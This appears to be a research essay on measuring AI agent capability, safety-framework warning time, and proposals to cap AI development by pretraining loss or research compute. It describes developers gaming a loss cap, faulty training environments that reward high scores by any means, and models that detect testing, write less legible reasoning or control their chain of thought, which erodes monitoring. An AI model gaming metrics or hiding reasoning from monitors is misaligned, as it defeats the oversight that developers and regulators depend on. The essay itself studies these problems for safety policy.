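If Mertens and colleagues are right about 2030, agents would complete between 32% and 76% of such projects by then. Slow progress on single tasks could thus look like a sudden jump to people who sell whole projects. The calculation leaves out the work of fitting the parts together, which would lower the project score, and any chance for the agent to correct its mistakes, which would raise it.

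Which score matters depends on how much work it takes to finish the job. A client who can see which three of the nine pages are bad and fix them in an hour has gained most of a website, but the client may save nothing if finding those pages requires checking every figure on all nine.

### Records from inside the laboratories

AI companies can also observe agents doing real work, not just tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes using an AI classifier to judge whether the company's coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. The company grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person.

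EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports results from a November update that used a revised method. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

These success rates fall sharply as tasks get longer. In October, success was 11 percentage points lower on tasks about twice as long as those in the shorter group, whereas in the MIT study a tenfold increase in length lowered it by less than seven. This supports the suspicion that the survey's format produced the flat curve, because OpenAI's agents had to find the right files and deal with whatever went wrong.

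Success varied even more by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If a tenth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing serving code, the overall rate would be 30%. If researchers then split their requests evenly, it would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

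That hypothetical shift adds 22 points, about as much as the real rise from 23% to 46%. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks has changed. Its September report noted an especially large increase in the use of agents for technical help and monitoring, the kind of work agents do best. But researchers were also giving agents more long and high-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

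Success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help are counted. In the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Including those successes would more than double the group's success rate compared with counting only successes without intervention. Fortune (2026) described these as tasks that took agents four to eight hours, but OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

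The September figures also left out every task whose outcome was unclear. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in open-ended research, where it may take months to find out whether an idea was good.

Interviews cover some of what the classifier misses. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", or low-quality output. METR also found weak judgement in its own tests. The OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

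Other companies' figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of all the company's research work, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

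Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, but that people remained involved and the whole process had not sped up significantly. This is consistent with high success rates on single tasks. If agents did half of a project's work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the project would still take half its original time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

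### Naam's gap between charts and workplaces

To argue that benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work, Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from the capability index with OpenAI's and Google's internal records. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). With estimates matched to the models in the companies' data, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, so the choice of model alone changes the result about fourfold.

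Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. A rough calculation from the two groups of tasks OpenAI reported supports this. The estimates in the table come from a logistic curve fitted to the two success rates for each month, with the groups treated as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
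| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon barely changed. A curve through two points can't establish either value, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than the shortest task used here. But a developer who wants agents to work unsupervised and one who is willing to check every result could reasonably disagree about how much progress OpenAI made.

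One of the three objections Naam's essay addresses is that the capability index may be the wrong starting point. But at five points per doubling, the index would have to be off by about 25 points to produce a 33-fold gap, and 25 points is more than the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold gap between OpenAI's internal results and those of the best models from any company, but not a gap that remains when the models match.

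The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, but a researcher may unknowingly ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to open a file it has no permission to read. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, correcting the October figures for them would raise the success rates to 58% and 44%, and the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 minutes. This is a large correction, but it narrows the gap by less than a factor of three.

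Differences in whose working time is measured could matter more, since METR's newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the same repairs. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who knows the company's code, 12 minutes on its scale could equal one to three and a half hours on METR's. This would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

Together, impossible tasks and different hours could account for most or all of the size of the gap. They can't easily explain why it is growing, because a fixed conversion factor would leave the growth rate unchanged. The gap would grow if researchers delegated harder work as agents improved, or if agents improved faster at benchmark tasks than at messy ones. OpenAI's published figures aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations. Naam's numbers are still the better guide for a manager at a similar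 company deciding what to delegate today.

### Telling better agents from better use of them

Records of real work include the missing permissions, vague requests and unfamiliar code that benchmarks leave out. They also change whenever people change their habits. The median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use was worth more than $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. OpenAI attributes such increases to more activity, more expensive models and changes in how the agents run. The Rundown AI adds that running time, which reached 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, is weak evidence of the quality of the results.

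Low use is just as ambiguous. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and agents have had time horizons of more than an hour since 2025, yet people still write their own emails. *Where's my ten minute AGI* acknowledges that people may be underusing AI, but gives more weight to another explanation, that the time horizons are measured on a narrow range of tasks.

A company could remove much of the confusion by saving a random sample of the tasks its staff delegated in one month, with the original files and software, and giving the same sample to each new model. The trend would then not be affected by changes in the mix of tasks or in the researchers' skill at delegating. People would need to check which tasks were possible and time colleagues on some of them, so that the hours are comparable with those on other scales. The company would also have to report results with and without human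 help, and count unclear outcomes instead of dropping them. The sample would soon become outdated as staff began delegating work that nobody would have given an agent when it was drawn. Adding a new sample every few months, while still running the old ones, would show whether agents are getting better at the same work or people are giving them different work.

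## How the choice of metric affects warning time

Developers measure agents partly to find out when a model will become dangerous. Several have published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they will need new safeguards. Warning time is the interval between a metric showing that a threshold is near and a system crossing it. A framework works only if the warning time is longer than the time the developer needs to respond.

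### What the thresholds measure

Most thresholds describe what someone could do with a model instead of giving a score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches a higher threshold, for new weapons, if it can replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

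Developers can check for such abilities by starting with the least demanding test that might rule them out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a typical sequence. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe, the developer can stop there. Otherwise, the developer tests whether the model can supply a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. If it can, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without.

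Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more quantitative. It is met if models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also included a rate. Its most severe level for AI self-improvement covered a model that could produce a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

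A developer that waits until a model reaches the threshold before acting has no time left, so it needs a lower alert level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used such levels to flag that a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on a buffer. A model that passed its tests was supposed to stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

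A buffer defined this way lasts for less time when progress is faster. Version 3.4 gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At double the rate of progress, which the policy equates with an 81-fold increase in a year, the buffer lasts about five months.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. In 2024 it considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which left the company to judge how far was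 sufficient.

### A warning-time calculation

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of 160 hours and an alert level at 40 hours, two doublings below. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, as it did for years, the alert gives 14 months of warning. If it doubles about every 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated, the alert gives just over seven months.

The developer can't use all of that time. If a model reaches the alert level just after a round of tests, nobody will notice until the next round. Running the tests typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR. The table assumes that tests happen every three months and take two weeks to run, and that the safeguards take six months to build.

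| | Seven-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert level to threshold | 14 months | 7.2 months |
| Left after waiting up to three months for a test | 11 months | 4.2 months |
| Left after a two-week evaluation | 10.5 months | 3.7 months |
| Left after six months of building safeguards | 4.5 months | 2.3 months too late |

Testing every six months would leave only 1.5 months to spare in the slow case, and the safeguards would be more than five months late in the fast one. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 because short deadlines risked rushed, lower-quality tests. Its current policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, with an extra analysis within 30 days if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

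The developer can also run the calculation backwards to find where to set the alert level. It needs 9.5 months in total, which is 1.4 doublings at the slow rate and 2.6 at the fast one, so the alert level should be about 62 hours in the slow case and 26 hours in the fast one. A developer that chose 62 hours when progress was slow, and didn't revise it after progress sped up, would start much too late.

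Measurement error can eliminate the remaining warning time. METR's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, but its interval extended to 729 minutes, or 1.2 doublings higher. An error of that size would remove about eight months of warning in the slow case, turning 4.5 months to spare into a delay of nearly four months. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours and the interval extended to 60 hours, so it would already have included a threshold set two doublings above the estimate, at 48 hours.

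The trend may also change after the alert. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6 when the model is halfway to the threshold, the developer has 10.6 months instead of 14, with only about one month to spare. Epoch AI's simulations suggest that recognising such a change takes two or three months even with a good index.

Scores also jump from one model to the next, even when the trend line looks smooth. The time horizon grew by about 1.2 doublings between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so an alert level set one doubling below a threshold might have given no warning. The gap between the alert level and the threshold should be larger than the biggest plausible jump between two tested models. Testing partly trained models would also help, though some tests reveal little before post-training.

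Outsiders get less warning than the developer. METR doesn't test every model and may publish a result long after it starts measuring. Its public page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. Developers also have stronger models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the Mythos models brought a single jump and no lasting acceleration, but that this became much harder to defend once METR included internal models.

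### Tests that everyone fails and tests that everyone passes

The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous abilities, but its scores show how little warning a test can give. If 50% had been a safety threshold, an evaluator who tested only in March and September would have seen a score near zero and then one above the threshold. Testing in July as well would have given about two months' notice, which is less than the usual interval between tests.

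A low score may also reflect a weak attempt to bring out the model's abilities. Anthropic found that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several tries and keeping the best. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of tries, and the tries are independent, it has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries. A single-try test would usually record a failure, even though an attacker could keep trying.

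Saturation causes the opposite problem. A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if any model with that ability would pass it and the model in question fails. Once a model passes, the test can no longer show whether the model has the dangerous ability, because a good model without it can also get full marks.

Some tests saturate well below 100%. Understanding AI reports that a model can't legitimately score much above 93% on MMLU, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later. A rule that required safeguards once a model scored 95% would probably never take effect, however capable models became.

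Anthropic ran out of usable tests for automated AI research in early 2026. Opus 4.6 reached the top of the evaluations Anthropic had used to show that earlier models were below its threshold for this capability, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. They said it could not. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

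Anthropic responded by changing what happens when the evidence is unclear. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to use a saturated test, because the developer takes the precaution even without proof of danger. But writing a report takes fairly little effort, and a developer may be less willing to delay a release on the same reasoning.

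### When the threshold is a rate of progress

Anthropic's doubled rate of progress is especially hard to detect in time, because a rate can only be measured over a period. Suppose the normal pace is 16.6 index points a year, Epoch AI's trend for the best models. In three months, the best score would rise by about four points at the normal pace and eight at double the pace. A leading model's score is uncertain by about three points in either direction, so three months of results might not distinguish the two. Six months would give a clearer answer, but by then the doubled rate would have produced a year's worth of normal progress.

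The comparison also needs an evenly spaced scale, so Lewis's objection to capability indexes affects a real safety decision.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed such a threshold, as happened with Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR's estimates of the speedup there ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, so some fell below the required doubling and others above it. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

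Anthropic reached the same conclusion on 10 November. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had judged in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the safety report covered a single model, not the trend across models.

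Nearly four months passed between the mid-July models and the determination, long enough for about one more doubling of the time horizon at the recent rate. Allowing a forecast to trigger the threshold helped, since Anthropic didn't have to wait for a model that clearly met it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A forecast's drawback is that it depends on judgement and, in this case, on internal evidence that outsiders mostly can't see.

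Informed forecasters can also misjudge the pace. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

Other measures might change earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. AI has to take over research work before that can speed up progress, so a rising share of research done by AI could give early warning of a doubling in the rate of progress. Nobody has yet shown how large the share must be before the rate doubles.

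### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute avoids many of these problems because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second will perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The number has no ceiling, doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, and is hard to hide from an inspector who can see the chips and their running time.

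Lawmakers have used training compute for these reasons. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will, and must then assess and reduce the risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so the European rule would cover the 90-day run above but the Californian one would not.

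Compute's weakness as a metric is that it measures what goes into a model. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes post-training, and a reply points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, a rule based only on 10^26 operations would have missed models that regulators would want to examine.

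Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold less protective over time. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for only about two years of this progress. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters will fail because better algorithms could soon make smaller, unmonitored clusters sufficient to train dangerous models.

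Anthropic has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold for training compute from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that relying on 10^26 alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He also wants regulation to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

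Compute is therefore better for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous. A low compute threshold will include many harmless models, but the burden is small if the only immediate duty is to run some tests. Using the same threshold to forbid a release would be much harder to justify.

### The case for pass-or-fail tests

A gradual metric makes planning possible but gives no obvious point at which to act. Nothing in particular changes when progress goes from 1.9 to 2.0 times its old rate, and a developer under commercial pressure can usually find a reasonable analysis that puts the rate just below the threshold. A pass-or-fail test agreed in advance is harder to reinterpret. If novices can complete a simulated attack only with a model's help, the developer can hardly argue that the difference is just one of degree.

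Open Philanthropy argues that commitments to act if a model crosses a threshold are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can agree to the same commitment as someone who doesn't expect them for decades, provided they both trust the tests.

A clear trigger doesn't guarantee that the developer will follow the rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 version separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that a developer pausing alone might leave less careful ones to set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that this broke promises many people had relied on when making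 important decisions.

Pass-or-fail tests can also reveal abrupt consequences that an average score hides. Suppose a group has four of the five skills it needs to make a biological weapon, and a new model can supply the fifth. The model's average score across hundreds of biology questions might be only a point or two higher than its predecessor's, even though the group, which was certain to fail before, might now succeed. A pass-or-fail test of the fifth skill would reveal the change.

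The main fault of tests for dangerous abilities is that their results come late. A positive result means the ability already exists, and the most realistic tests are slow because they need human participants. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month study takes most of a doubling period, so its result may describe a model the developer has already replaced.

A framework can reduce the problem by using a gradual metric to start preparations and a pass-or-fail test to decide on release. In the worked example, the developer would begin building safeguards when the time horizon reached about 26 hours, or earlier if the upper end of the interval reached that point first. It would also start testing monthly instead of every three months, which recovers up to two months of warning. Before release, it would run the strict pass-or-fail test and apply the safeguards unless the result clearly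 ruled out the dangerous ability.

This works only if the gradual metric predicts the strict result. METR's time horizon may predict it for automated AI research or hacking, which resemble the tasks used to measure the time horizon, but it predicts poorly for biological weapons. A better early measure for those would be the share of steps that novices complete correctly in a laboratory simulation, which the developer could record in the same study that gives the pass-or-fail result.

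Acting early will sometimes mean acting unnecessarily. A developer that goes by the upper end of an interval 1.2 doublings wide will start four to eight months earlier than the central estimate suggests. Starting early is acceptable for building a safeguard the developer will probably need for a later model anyway. Holding back a finished model for that long is much harder to justify, because customers lose the benefits in the meantime and a competitor may release something similar with weaker protection.

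## Proposals to cap development at a measured level

If only one developer holds back a model, it may lose customers to a less careful competitor. In late 2026, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several outside groups therefore discussed limits that all the leading developers would follow, an approach they call pacing.

A cap on development changes what developers want from a capability metric. A company that uses a metric only to track progress and make plans wants it to be accurate. Once the metric decides whether the company may train its next model, the company gains by changing the score without changing the model's ability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. Developers have long inflated their benchmark scores, but under a cap they would try to lower them.

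### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly to prepare for shared safety standards. He had written in September that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

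His November post, which Davidmanheim quotes, proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and would then agree on the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, partly because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

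Pachocki gave no figure for the first limit and didn't say who would enforce it. His colleagues at OpenAI told critics that he wasn't making a specific proposal. OpenAI would soon reach a limit set at 0.70, where he expects further transformative abilities to begin. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the company's unreleased November model at 0.732. At the rate of decline that Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

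Pretraining loss has advantages as the metric for a cap. It reflects a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which some dangerous behaviour may arise.

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses, which Larsen and colleagues discuss in their analysis for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is that laboratories are hard to compare. Anthropic's first model, Claude 1, had a loss of 0.313 on the company's own test text in March 2023, while GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. If both companies applied a minimum loss of 0.70 to their own figures, Anthropic would have been in breach since Claude 1. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared test text. It would have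 to be secret, because a developer that knew the text could deliberately train its model to predict it badly.

Loss also isn't tied to tests that people can act on, which makes it hard to justify a limit of 0.70 over one of 0.72. Nobody knows how low loss can go, so it's hard to say how many further limits will be needed. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about either weakness, since both concern when to slow down and they think the time is now. That answer won't persuade a government or company that wants to know why development should stop at this level and not the next.

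The remaining weakness, and the most serious, is that a cap on loss doesn't limit progress outside pretraining. Ivanov calculates from downloadable models that a cap could at most slow progress to 52% of its usual pace, so that a year's worth of improvement would take about 23 months. The actual slowdown may be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. Such researchers could then most likely build still smarter systems without breaking the cap.

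### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and he published Anthropic's loss record in return. However, he objects to basing a limit on loss.

His first objection is that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his conclusion that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, but not the most. This makes loss unsuitable for a safety limit, because a regulator needs to know that every permitted model is too weak to be dangerous, and loss can at best show that a prohibited model is strong.

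Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists several methods. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, and changing that schedule can leave the loss higher. They could also add a second training goal, or switch to text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token. Or they could let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, and in each case reinforcement learning could still produce an equally good final model.

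A capability index is harder to push down. A company can lower its score by selling a worse product or by lying about the one it has, and Kaplan expects auditors to catch a lie more easily. It can also test the model with a poor harness, the software used to run the model. The harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, so an auditor would have to check the test setup as carefully as the model.

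The third objection is that a cap would push companies towards smaller pretrained models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. A company might move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it wouldn't count towards the cap. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach a model to pursue a high score by any means. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

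Kaplan supports this with automated alignment audits of four models that entered post-training in the same batch. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest pretrained model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The audits also compare different pretrained models, whereas Kaplan worries about what happens when a company gives the same pretrained model far more reinforcement learning. The faulty environments are more direct evidence for that concern.

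Better pretraining can also make models harder to oversee. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan accepts these findings but expects monitoring models to improve as well. The two companies therefore disagree about whether stronger pretraining or heavier reinforcement learning does more harm to oversight, and four audit scores aren't enough to settle the question.

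Days before Kaplan's post, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability evaluations but hadn't named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan proposed that companies keep pretraining loss as an early warning and also track a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the results. The plan fits with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model in its own capability research.

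Combining these metrics could still expose a company that games one of them, but it requires a rule for when they give conflicting results, as loss and the capability index did for most of 2024 and 2025. A rule that lets any single metric stop development would stop it needlessly after one false alarm, while a company could avoid a cap that requires all the metrics to reach their limits by gaming only one.

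### The model that never writes Z

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which no company trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this pause would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

Their example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z, and so has infinite perplexity on any text that includes one, shows how a developer could game a cap. An infinite value would alert an auditor, but the developer could instead make Z very unlikely. Suppose one token in 500 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those a one-in-ten-billion chance. The loss on such a token is about 23, which raises the average by about 0.045. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then measure about 0.735 and appear to comply with a minimum loss of 0.70, though it would be as capable as before in every other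 respect.

Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the pretraining code and data, and to give any suspicious model extra training that might bring out hidden ability. Brief training on ordinary text would probably restore the missing Z and lower the loss again. But a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text, because it sincerely believes the method works better. If this worsens the ordinary loss, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the company has cheated.

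Opinions differ on how easily developers could game loss as a metric. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise perplexity with only trivial harm to the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible metrics would be easier to game, but agreed that deliberately sabotaging a model's performance on a known dataset would be simple. Larsen and colleagues hope the companies would amend the standard as new tricks appeared.

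### Advances that pile up behind a limit

A cap on models doesn't stop research into better ways of making them. Lorica reports Anthropic's point that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of discoveries that a company has made but is not yet allowed to use at full scale.

Loss is useful for monitoring because it usually changes in small steps, but a limit on it could produce the flat line and sudden jump that evaluators want to avoid. For example, companies might hold their loss at 0.70 for a year, when at the recent rate it would have fallen to about 0.54. If researchers kept making progress at half that rate through small experiments, the first full-sized model after the limit ended could have a loss of about 0.62. That drop of 0.08 in one release would be as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to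 GPT-4.

The stored discoveries are dangerous even while the limit holds. Someone could leak or steal them, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up quickly. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole them, the companies would probably end the slowdown at once.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that a cap on loss creates less than a cap on general capability would, because companies can keep using their advances in post-training. A delay is worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also limited research into pretraining methods.

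### Limits on research compute

Capping the computing power used for research would address the overhang more directly. Experiments need chips, so researchers with fewer chips would make fewer discoveries. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, then shift much of it from capability research to serving customers and safety work. The table gives the paper's illustrative example, with rounded figures.

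| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that block misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Proponents of a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

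Like training compute, research compute has no maximum value and a company can count it directly, but the same chips produce more progress as algorithms improve. A cap on research compute has the advantage of covering both pretraining and reinforcement learning. However, a cap set as a percentage of a company's total compute allows more research compute as the company grows. If total compute triples in a year, a 15% share at the end of the year equals 45% of the original total.

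A limit that applies to only one kind of work may achieve little. The Next Web reports that in August OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure environments after signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. This suggests that chips a narrow rule takes from one project will soon be used for another. It doesn't show that a broad cap would fail, because OpenAI wasn't trying to reduce its total.

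A broad cap depends on a definition of capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for that definition. Restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown must remain substantial even if companies relabel or adjust their work to escape the restriction, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify an activity. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition. It would leave companies free to spend their remaining resources on safety and to serve outside customers, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

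The boundary between safety work and capability research remains unclear. A company that trains a model to find security holes in its own software can call this safety work, but the training also makes the model a better programmer. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress, though they ignore activities that use very little computing power. This makes the cap safer but discourages some useful safety research, since any large project that might also improve a model would count against the limit.

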